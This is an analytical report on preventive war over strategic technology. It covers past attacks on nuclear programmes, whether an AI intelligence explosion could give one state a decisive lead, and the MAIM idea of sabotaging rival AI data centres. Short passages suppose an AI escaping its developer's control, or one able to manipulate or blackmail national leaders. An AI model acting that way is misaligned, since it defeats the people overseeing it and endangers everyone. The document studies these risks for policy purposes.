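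By August 1969 China had nuclear weapons, and Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. The Soviet Union threatened to attack Chinese nuclear facilities. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the Soviet Union seriously considered an attack, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether it meant the threat. The two governments began border talks that October, so the threat may have been intended to make China negotiate. Either way, an attack was still conceivable even though China had a small, vulnerable arsenal.

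### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iranian aircraft had attacked the reactor the previous September, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but had done little damage. Iraq had put the most important part of its nuclear programme in one place and had fought Israel in several wars. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that an Iraqi bomb would have meant another Holocaust. So q seemed high and L enormous, with no apparent risk of nuclear retaliation for an attack.

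It is less clear that the attack worked. France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme afterwards, which set the programme back. But later evidence suggests that Iraq did not intend to make plutonium for weapons in that reactor, and that the bombing led it to begin a more determined effort to build them. Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon when the Gulf War interrupted that effort in 1991.

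*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) provides the most systematic evidence on such decisions. It covers the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons. Serious consideration included a leader authorising a strike, asking another country for help with one or arguing for one in private. In the statistical analysis, three conditions made such cases more likely: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic target and conflicting foreign policy interests.

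*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme modestly. The wartime attacks were less effective because attackers often missed or did not know where the important facilities were. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime attacks, Israel's on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their facilities in one place.

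Governments have considered peacetime strikes much more often than they have carried them out. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s the Soviet Union asked the United States to help attack a South African plant. The United States came close to striking North Korea in 1994, before the two governments reached a deal.

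The 2010 study also found that the prospect of military retaliation does not deter states from attacking nuclear programmes. This appears to contradict the argument that fear of retaliation kept the peace in the three main cases, but the targets in the study had no nuclear weapons and so could not threaten nuclear retaliation. The data also include attacks that were considered as well as those that were launched, so the finding may apply more to considering attacks than to launching them. Fuhrmann writes that the severe military consequences of an attack helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that India feared international condemnation if it attacked Kahuta.

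In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran less likely than press coverage implied, partly because Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States. They also expected strikes on its scattered facilities not to work very well. Israel and Iran exchanged direct missile and air attacks in 2024, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The 2024 exchanges fit Fuhrmann and Kreps's view that violent conflict makes such bombing more likely. The bombing also shows that a government may attack a dispersed programme if it thinks even a temporary delay is worthwhile.

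### When force would be more likely

The clearest warning sign of an attack is that the target cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons. Japan did not risk nuclear retaliation when it attacked in 1941, nor did Israel in 1981 and 2007. States have considered attacking nuclear-armed rivals but have very rarely done so. Iraq was an exception in 1991, when it was already at war with the United States and its allies. It fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a long way. But an attack is not inevitable even when the target has no nuclear weapons, as the United States showed in 1964 when it decided not to attack China's nuclear facilities.

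Force is also more tempting when it would solve the attacker's problem. Destroying one reactor or capturing an oilfield can look like a solution, but using force against an export rule or a research effort spread across a continent does not, unless the attacker would be satisfied with delay.

A lagging power is most likely to use force when its leaders refuse to accept the peaceful alternative. Outsiders may think the country has a reasonable way out, as Japan did, while its own government regards taking it as surrender. The risk grows if the government is also using up something it cannot replace, because its options then get worse the longer it waits. None of the three main cases combined these conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union could restore their security with weapons they knew how to build, and China's companies could continue to work with fewer chips.

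Leaders are more likely to assume the worst about what a rival will do with its lead if the two sides have fought before. If they are already at war, leaders have much less reason to hold back from an attack, because their side has already suffered many of the harms of fighting.

An attack is also hard to time. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that attacks delayed nuclear programmes only when they came well before the threat was imminent. At that stage the attacker has the weakest legal case and the least evidence that the technology will work. If a government waits for better evidence, the rival may disperse its facilities first. Fear of missing the chance could therefore lead a government to attack on a forecast as poor as the one behind the missile gap.

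## Whether an AI lead would be faster, larger and harder to reverse

The three lagging powers all had time to respond peacefully to their rivals' technology. Some researchers think a rival's lead in advanced AI would leave much less time. In terms of the inequality, they expect a trailing state to face an enormous loss, L, and to have peaceful means of averting only a small share of it, m. Their main reason is that AI might take over the work of improving AI.

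### The argument for a decisive lead

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how an AI lead could become decisive. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would perform most cognitive tasks, including AI research, at least as well as the most competent humans. Developers could run many copies of an AGI at once. The copies would build better AI, which would do better research, and this cycle, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, could soon produce superintelligence. The first state to go through one might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all its rivals.

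Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, spell out what would have to be true for such a lead to be decisive. They do not defend these assumptions. They adopt them to show that anyone who accepts them should fear a race to superintelligence instead of joining it. Taken together, the two papers suggest an argument with five premises:

1. AI systems will take over most of the work of AI research.
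2. Progress will then speed up sharply, even though improvements become harder to find.
3. Rivals will not catch up, by research or by copying, before the leader can use its advantage.
4. The leader will turn its AI into military power quickly enough to take away its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.
5. The leader will keep control of its AI, and its rivals will have no good reason to trust its restraint.

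The argument depends heavily on speed. Katzke and Futerman explain that a leader who pulled away gradually would probably never gain a decisive advantage, because its rivals would see what was coming and could spy or intervene, and the technology would have time to spread to them. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that reaching AGI first may be worth little if the runner-up is only one step behind. If AI progress is divided into levels, the leader might need to be at level 30 while its rival is still at level 15.

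### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI companies already use their own systems for much of their research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. The paper also estimates that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company would have enough compute for the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

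More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because each discovery may be harder to make than the last. If AI capability takes twelve months to double, and better AI then cuts the time for each later doubling by 30 percent, the sixth doubling takes two months and all six take about three years. If each doubling instead takes 30 percent longer than the one before, the sixth alone takes almost four years.

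Economists use a number called r, the returns to research effort, to summarise whether researchers improve faster than problems get harder. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite historical estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

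Several things could prevent such rapid progress. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the supply of internet text will soon grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI may also be unable to do some essential part of the research. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which is a serious obstacle if capability is supposed to double every two months. Developers can partly avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, but nobody knows how much improvement this allows.

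Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress could already accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute. In their basic model, it can if

a + bc > 1.

Here a is the percentage by which algorithmic discovery speeds up when existing algorithms are 1 percent more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. That help depends on c, the percentage gain in AI capability from 1 percent more efficient algorithms, and b, the percentage gain in the speed of discovery from 1 percent more capable AI. If a = 0.4, b = 1 and c = 0.5, then a + bc is 0.9 and progress gradually slows. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and b rises to 1.4, then a + bc is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

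Cunningham and colleagues compare the model with real data using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculate that a one-point gain would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Since AI agents that write code arrived, the actual increase has been around 9 percent. By this measure, no self-sustaining acceleration has begun, although the effect has been growing. The estimate is rough because it relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers and because the threshold comes from a simple model.

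A public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible also suggests that AI agents had not yet replaced human researchers. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, an average gain of about 4 percent each. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that people worked about 16 hours for each 1 percent gain in speed, mostly on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

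Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* treats AI that can fully build its own successors as a future possibility. Some forecasters think it is close. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The update's title says the intelligence explosion now looks likely in 2027.

The evidence for heavy automation of AI research is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an explosion. An explosion might also be narrower than the argument requires, because, as Cunningham and colleagues point out, AI could become very good at improving algorithms without improving as quickly at other work. A state whose AI excelled at training models might still be only average at military tasks such as finding submarines.

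### What a six-month lag would mean

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of about seven months, according to the Epoch estimate discussed earlier. What such a lag means depends on how fast capability is growing. If a follower always reaches each level six months after the leader, the leader's capability relative to the follower's is

2^(6 ÷ doubling time in months).

| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
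|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 4 months | 2.8 |
| 2 months | 8 |
| 1 month | 64 |

The follower can therefore fall much further behind in capability while staying the same number of months behind. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and both states' AI doubles in capability every twelve months. In January the leader's AI starts doubling every two months, and in July the follower's does too. By July the leader's AI has gone from 1.4 times as capable as the follower's to 8 times, and the ratio stays there while both continue at the faster pace. If the leader's AI then hits a limit and slows to its old pace while the follower's keeps doubling every two months, the ratio falls back to 1.4 within six months. The leader would have a large advantage only during the rapid growth and for a few months afterwards.

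The follower's position is much worse if it cannot speed up, perhaps because it lacks compute. After a year the leader has gone through six doublings and the follower one, and the ratio between them is about 45. The follower would need five and a half years at its old pace to reach the leader's current level.

#### Why this is not a ratio of military power

A state with eight times the AI capability would not have eight times the military power. "Eight times" could mean that the state's AI gets the same results with an eighth of the compute, or that the AI can complete tasks that are eight times as long. Neither measures how many missiles the state can build or how many ships it can sink.

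New weapons also need factories, testing and trained crews. If a missile takes one year to design and three to test and produce, AI that makes design eight times faster cuts the total from four years to a little over three. AI might also speed up the later stages, but not necessarily by as much. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons.

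Cyberattacks are the most likely exception, because a state can use new software almost as soon as it is written. Chan and colleagues cite cyberspace as one area where an intelligence explosion could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one. Even there, a breakthrough might help the defender find and repair its weaknesses first.

### Could the follower catch up?

A follower has some lasting advantages. It can read published research and study open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It can also distil a stronger model, as OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese companies of doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that if each further gain from compute and data costs more than the last, the leader has to spend more to stay ahead than the follower spends to catch up.

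A lagging power could close the gap fastest by stealing a model's weights, or parameters, which would give it the finished model without the cost of making it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale on which only level five would reliably keep out the best-resourced state hackers. In 2025 they put AI companies at level two or three and doubted that a few months of quick fixes could raise them to four or five.

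But stolen weights are only a copy of one model. If the leader's AI doubles in capability every two months, a thief who makes no further progress will be behind by a factor of eight again after six months. To keep up, the thief would have to steal repeatedly or use the stolen model to start an intelligence explosion of its own. The second option needs skilled engineers and a great deal of compute.

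A leader with more compute may keep an advantage even after a rival copies its model. If two states had the same model but one had nine times the compute, that state could run nine times as many AI researchers. Those researchers would sometimes duplicate each other's work, so they would not make nine times the progress, but they could also run more experiments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) notes that a small initial lead might compound into a much larger one for this kind of reason.

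The leader could also close off some of the follower's ways of catching up. Companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, and during an intelligence explosion they might not sell them at all, so rivals could not train on the outputs. If the leader also stopped publishing its methods and releasing weights, followers would have to rely on espionage and their own research. The seven-month average comes from a period when most of these routes were open, so it may underestimate the lag if they close.

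Katzke and Futerman argue that better security creates a different danger for the leader, because rivals that can't keep pace by stealing its work have more reason to consider force. In the inequality, successful espionage raises m, so preventing it makes an attack more tempting. This is not a reason for the leader to leave its models unprotected, since terrorists could steal them as well as worried governments.

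### Could nuclear retaliation survive?

A country leading in AI could dominate another nuclear power only if it could escape nuclear retaliation. Fearon, whose theory of the commitment problem appears earlier in this report, argues that even superintelligence is unlikely to make this possible. His chapter is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House.

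The leader would need to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of those that survived. Fearon cites North Korea as an example of how little other kinds of strength matter. Its economy is tiny compared with America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has not been able to make it give them up.

#### Submarines

An attacker would have to find every missile submarine at sea and destroy them all at about the same time. AI could help by combining faint signals from many sensors. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that this problem may be too hard for any computer, however intelligent its software, because the information is incomplete and there are too many possible combinations. The defender can make it harder by adding decoys. The attacker would also need enough sensors and weapons in the right parts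 of the ocean, which better software alone would not provide.

Fearon mentions a suggestion that, if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not follow. A lake is much smaller to search or bombard than an ocean, so this looks like a last resort.

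#### Mobile missiles

Missiles on trucks are probably easier for AI to find than submarines, because satellites can photograph them and AI is good at analysing images. But an attacker would have to follow a truck continuously or strike from much closer, because a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour can move up to 30 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an ICBM.

The defender can also use decoys and choose its routes at random. Fearon points out that even a superintelligence could not predict a coin toss made in private, because it would not have the information it needed.

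Small chances of failure add up when an attacker must destroy many targets. An attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of six submarines and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 mobile launchers would have only a 27 percent chance of destroying them all, if these chances were independent. In reality they would be connected, because one breakthrough might expose the whole submarine force and one software fault might ruin the whole attack. Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate the attack's chances of success, because nobody could rehearse it realistically.

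#### Missile defence

As with SDI, even an imperfect defence might stop a weakened retaliation. If a first strike left 20 warheads and the defence had a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, two would get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all would be only 12 percent. Better AI could improve the defence's odds.

A state can counter a rival's improved missile defences in many ways. Fearon lists decoys, hypersonic missiles that change course in flight, and weapons that travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit. A state can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences. A desperate government could also smuggle bombs into its rival's territory before a war. Fearon compares this to drug smuggling, and notes that Ukraine smuggled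 drones deep into Russia to attack airfields.

#### Command systems

A cyberattack on the systems that transmit launch orders would need far less hardware than a hunt for submarines. Fearon proposes isolating these systems more thoroughly from outside networks and protecting messages with random codes on paper. Even a successful cyberattack would probably disable the weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy them or overthrow the government in that time.

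He concedes that these precautions would fail against an AI that could manipulate or blackmail almost anyone, including a country's leaders. He considers such an AI fanciful, and adds that if one existed, nuclear weapons might be among the lesser worries.

#### How strong is Fearon's case?

Fearon is most convincing about attacks that need a lot of equipment. A leading power might design an ocean-wide sensor network in a week, but it would still have to build and install it, and its rival could respond in the meantime. Many of the responses use existing technology, as the Soviet countermeasures to SDI did.

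These responses take time, however, and Fearon does not claim that existing forces would be safe without them. A government that began to isolate its command systems or build decoys only after its rival's AI had started doubling every two months might finish too late. The Soviet Union had far longer to plan its countermeasures. A trailing state could gain time by starting before it knew whether an intelligence explosion was coming.

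Rendall and colleagues make a more basic objection. Humans speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to imagine how humans might defeat them. A threat that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. This is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it doesn't help us estimate how likely he is to be wrong. As Fearon points out, if we assume that a superintelligence can do anything that physics allows, no defence is worth discussing.

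### When the fear is mistaken

A lead in AI can be dangerous even if it would never defeat a nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues warn that unjustified fears of a first strike could make governments quick to use force in a crisis. Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the RAND collection, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. The supposed missile gap had no basis in fact, but it affected American spending and a presidential election.

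A mistaken belief in an AI gap might be harder to correct. Satellite photographs settled the argument about Soviet missiles, but they cannot show what a model running inside a data centre can do. Even the developers' tests are imprecise, and outsiders may not know that the newest model exists. Rendall and colleagues add that two states could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning, because each might misjudge the other's AI or fail to notice that hackers had already compromised its own systems.

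Private companies' achievements can also look like state power. Patell and Guest cite a study of how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. The military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

It is less clear whether faster progress would make such mistakes more likely. Sarah Kreps, who also contributed to the RAND collection, thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close AGI is, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. But Miles Brundage argues in the same volume that racing leads developers to neglect safety and could make a state feel that it must strike before it loses its deterrent. Kreps's proposal depends on openness, which is hard to reconcile with a race because states that expect a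 decisive advantage have good reason to hide how close they are to it.

Fearon thinks leaders would rarely plan a nuclear first strike just because AI had improved their chances. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first. In the terms used earlier, a war that began this way would be preemptive, even if the fear of AI behind it had grown over several years.

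Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That disbelief could reduce the danger for a while, since those policymakers would have little reason to start a war over it. But a government that ignored the subject would also be less likely to protect its nuclear forces in time, and it might then change its mind suddenly.

### How much a trailing state could lose, and recover

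If Fearon is right, nuclear weapons would protect a trailing state from the two worst outcomes, which are being invaded and having to submit to its rival's demands on matters of vital interest. He describes conflict without nuclear weapons as a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting some risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

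The trailing state could still lose a great deal. Its rival might grow much richer, break into its computer networks and win limited wars over places that neither side would risk a nuclear war to hold. In Fearon's example of Taiwan, better AI targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack, but it could also help the United States sink a Chinese invasion fleet. He guesses that AI would favour defenders on the whole, because attackers have to expose themselves to advance.

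The value of m is fairly high for the threat to a state's survival, because the state can do much to keep its ability to retaliate at a cost it can afford. It is lower for the economic loss and the loss of influence, because recovering those would require the state to catch up in AI or obtain access to its rival's systems. States have seldom considered such losses worth a nuclear war.

The conclusion changes if there is even a modest chance that Fearon is wrong. If the five premises are independent and each has an even chance of being true, the chance that all are true is about 3 percent. But an explosion fast enough to satisfy the second premise would make the third and fourth more likely, so the true figure could be several times higher. A government that considered domination by its rival as bad as its own destruction might not ignore a risk of that size.

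How frightening the risk is depends partly on what the leader would do with its advantage. A promise of restraint would be hard to believe, because it is an extreme case of Fearon's commitment problem. Patell and Guest explain that the gains from breaking the promise could exceed any penalty the leader had accepted in advance, and that a future government might not share the aims of the one that made the promise. They also point out that a rival would not need complete reassurance. If it doubted that a decisive advantage was possible, that the leader would obtain one or that the advantage would last, a modest increase in its trust in the leader could be enough to keep it from attacking.

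The leader might also lose control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rapid progress leaves less time to make the technology safe, and they count this risk as a reason to doubt that an intelligence explosion would give any government a decisive advantage. An AI that escaped the leader's control could also threaten the trailing state, whose nuclear force was designed to deter governments and might not deter an AI that had no cities to lose.

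## Whether an attack on a rival's AI programme could work, and whether leaders would order one

A trailing state that expected domination might try to disable its rival's AI programme before the lead became decisive. Whether an attack makes sense depends on how much of the loss it would avert (q), what it would cost (K) and how much it would add to the chance of nuclear retaliation (r). In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that sabotage would be fairly easy. They predict a standoff they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which no great power dares to seek dominance through AI because its rivals would disable the attempt.

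### How MAIM would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think a state would fear both the success and the failure of a rival's project to build superintelligence. A rival that built it and kept control could dominate everyone else, while one that lost control would endanger everyone. The Soviet Union had no comparable fear of failure in 1983, since an American missile defence that did not work would have done it no harm. With AI, a state might want to stop a rival even if it trusted the rival's intentions, because it doubted that the rival's engineers could control the system.

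They expect attacks to escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying on its rival's projects to learn how advanced they were. It could then sabotage them covertly, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supplies, and finally strike the buildings. The early steps are cheaper and less likely to start a war, and gradual escalation gives the leading state several chances to stop. If the leading state can foresee this, it has little reason to spend a fortune on a project that its rivals will wreck.

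The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff between nuclear powers that can destroy each other. The threat under MAIM is preventive, because a state threatens to attack a rival that has attacked nobody. That makes it harder to believe than a nuclear power's threat to retaliate after an attack.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's essay from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the trailing power. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to bring down the Communist Party or end China's status as a great power at about 70 percent. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would attack and delay American AI by at least six months at about 60 percent. If that happened, he puts the chance that the United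 States would back down at 60 percent. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that all three claims hold.

Delaney's figures also imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause such a delay, and a 17 percent chance that the United States faces them and refuses to back down. He counts cyberattacks as well as missile strikes, so the 42 percent is not an estimate of the risk of war. The three probabilities he starts from are one researcher's judgements. Lowering each by ten points reduces the 25 percent to 15, and raising each by ten points increases it to 39.

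### What an attack would achieve

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was RAND's first response to the proposal. Mazarr restates its main objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney, by contrast, says compute is currently very centralised and relatively easy to sabotage or destroy.

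Whether an attack could work depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a country has half of its AI compute in five enormous data centres and the rest in 300 smaller ones. An attacker that wanted to end all AI research there would have to hit hundreds of sites. To interrupt the largest training runs, it would need to hit only the five enormous centres, but that would only delay the programme.

The delay might be short. If an attack halved the leader's compute for a year and progress were proportional to compute, the leader would make six months' progress that year and lose a six-month lead. If progress instead rose with the square root of compute, because researchers learn less from each additional experiment, the leader would lose only about three and a half months.

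The models would probably survive the destruction of a data centre, because developers save copies at intervals during training and can keep copies of the weights in several places. The developers would lose the machines and the work done since the last save. Their researchers would still know how they had built the model, just as the knowledge behind SDI would have survived an attack on the laboratories.

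A leading power might also continue its AI programme in hardened underground data centres, or spread each training run over many sites. Delaney notes that preparing for this would take a lot of time and money, and that a rival could use the time to catch up. The threat of an attack could therefore slow the leading power even if no one attacked.

The value of a delay depends on how the attacker uses it. In six months, the attacker might be able to isolate its nuclear command systems from outside networks, a precaution Fearon proposes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, or finish a competing model. A state with no such plan would soon face the same threat from an angrier and better-protected rival. Israel's bombing of Osirak similarly seems to have strengthened Iraq's determination to build a bomb.

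Sabotage could also work by making the leading country distrust its own AI. According to Delaney, China might tamper with American training runs, or just claim to have done so, and the United States might then hesitate to use the models for sensitive military work. But a false claim takes almost no effort to make, so the United States might learn to ignore such claims.

### Knowing when to attack

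AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear strike is a single, unmistakable event. Delaney points out that even the most obvious red line, AI that speeds up its own development, has no clear point at which it is crossed. A leading power could add compute and enlarge its training runs in steps too small to provoke an attack.

He also gives replies to this objection, drawing partly on Hendrycks and Khoja's response to the critics. A vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would shoot. A state can also show where its limits lie by starting with small attacks and stopping if the rival slows down.

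These replies explain how a threat might restrain the leading state better than they explain how the trailing state would decide to carry it out. A pilot can see a jet cross a border, but Chinese leaders would have to judge from intelligence reports whether an unfinished American system was about to threaten their survival. Mazarr finds it hard to imagine intelligence good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney expects Chinese spies to follow American AI closely, but he concedes that predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is far harder than tracking its development. The missile gap also arose partly from the difficulty of prediction, since the CIA had counted Soviet missile tests fairly accurately.

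Secret weapons also make poor deterrents. Fearon argues that states hide their strength, and Delaney extends the point to superintelligence in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. It also applies to sabotage. A state that has found a way into its rival's data centres cannot prove it without helping the rival fix the weakness. If it keeps quiet, the rival may race ahead because it does not know how vulnerable it is.

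### The risk of retaliation

The value of r would differ greatly between covert interference with a training run and a missile strike on American soil. Delaney observes that no two nuclear-armed rivals have yet fought a major war directly against each other, and a Chinese strike on the United States would risk starting one. The attacker might also misjudge how serious its action looked, because the same data centre may train AI models and run software for banks or the armed forces. An attack meant to slow AI research could therefore look like the start of a larger attack.

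The American government would also take a risk by retaliating against a nuclear power. Delaney thinks American voters would care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world through AI, and that this would favour a negotiated settlement. China could make a settlement easier by agreeing to slow its own AI development. If China kept racing while sabotaging its rival, the United States would be more likely to escalate. The United States might also mistake a sincere Chinese warning for a bluff, since China has not acted on many of its past "final warnings".

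Many policymakers may dismiss superintelligence, but Rendall and colleagues warn that leaders might risk nuclear war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if leaders could see that an intelligence explosion had begun. The crisis shows that governments will sometimes accept a serious danger of nuclear war, but it is weaker evidence that they would strike first, because Kennedy chose a naval blockade and a bargain over the air strike that several of his advisers favoured.

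### When leaders would choose to attack

Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse the decision more systematically in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, quotes their framework's four variables in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

One factor is the expected shift in the balance of power. Leaders have most reason to attack if they think AGI will quickly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that whoever gets it first will keep the advantage. In the inequality, these beliefs raise L and lower m. If armies and companies adopt AI slowly, as they did most earlier technologies, a trailing state can expect time to catch up.

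Another factor is how well a preventive strategy would work, which corresponds to q. This includes the questions about dispersed compute and surviving models, and whether the attacker could repeat its attacks as the rival rebuilt.

The framework also includes the losses each strategy would bring, which the inequality divides between K and rN. These losses differ so much between covert sabotage, a raid on one site and a general war that a government that rejects one may still accept another.

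The remaining variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Conflict here includes war and excessive demands that the rival would make once it was stronger. The inequality has no separate term for this belief, but it affects L, because leaders fear a rival's lead less when the rival seems unlikely to exploit it. Patell and Guest want the United States to influence this belief by demonstrating restraint, and they note that researchers differ dramatically on how likely a preventive war over AI is.

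In the RAND study *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Demelash consider three scenarios and conclude that the probability of war is low. They also find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. In the abstract, they make the same comparison for preventive attacks, which need not grow into wars.

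If they are right, the leader is the state to worry about most. The history of nuclear weapons gives this some support, since the United States was far ahead of China when American officials considered bombing the Chinese nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, while a trailing state would have to rely on a forecast. The leader would also have more to gain, because a successful attack would prolong its monopoly, whereas a trailing state that succeeded would probably only return to the race. But a leader could first try to protect its monopoly without force, for example through export controls.

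Clark thinks the future of conflict over AI probably depends on whether national leaders come to believe in AGI. He sees a dilemma for their advisers, because warning leaders how powerful AI might become could help them prepare but also give them more reason to consider an attack.

A RAND exercise provides similar evidence. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes sessions in which participants advised on an AI crisis under a simulated national security adviser. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. However, participants do not have to live with a war, and they may give different advice in a real crisis.

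#### Making an attack less useful

A leader can reduce q by building more data centres, protecting them better and ensuring no single site is essential. Clark reports this as one of the RAND study's recommendations. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) develop the idea into a national policy in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Whether or not the United States wins the race, they want it to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The defences would raise m, so the United States would have less reason to fear falling behind.

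MAIM works only if AI projects remain vulnerable. Delaney explains that a government that wanted MAIM to succeed might put data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and avoid the strictest security so that rivals could see what it was doing. A government that preferred to race would harden its data centres and threaten severe retaliation.

Hardening data centres could also be dangerous while under way, because a rival that expects sabotage to become impossible in two years has a reason to act before then. A power shift creates the same pressure in Fearon's theory. The leading state would find it hard to relieve that pressure because it could not easily prove that the newly protected centres were harmless.

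Even a successful MAIM standoff might not last, since either side could try to build superintelligence in secret. Delaney therefore thinks its stability depends on whether each government can verify what the other is doing. He also separates whether MAIM will happen from whether anyone should want it. People who think superintelligence can't be made safe without a long pause may accept some sabotage to get one, while those who fear nuclear war most may prefer that nobody attacks.

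### Sabotage between peace and war

The inequality compares an open attack with a peaceful response, but a state could also combine its peaceful response with covert sabotage. In the earlier example, the peaceful response averts a tenth of the loss and costs 5. An open attack averts half of the loss, costs 10 and adds a 10 percent chance of nuclear retaliation that would cost 500. Suppose that adding covert sabotage to the peaceful response would avert another tenth of the loss, cost another 2 and add a 1 percent chance of nuclear retaliation. The table gives the total cost of each choice, including the loss it fails to avert.

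| Loss if the state does nothing | Peaceful response | Peaceful response and sabotage | Open attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | **50** | 52 | 85 |
| 100 | 95 | **92** | 110 |
| 200 | 185 | 172 | **160** |

Sabotage is the least damaging choice for a trailing state when the loss is between 70 and 160, so the state could use it against a threat that would not justify a war. But if sabotage added a 3 percent chance of nuclear retaliation instead of 1 percent, it would not be the least damaging choice at any level of loss. The case for sabotage therefore depends heavily on whether the victim notices it, knows whom to blame, and treats it as a crime, espionage or an attack.

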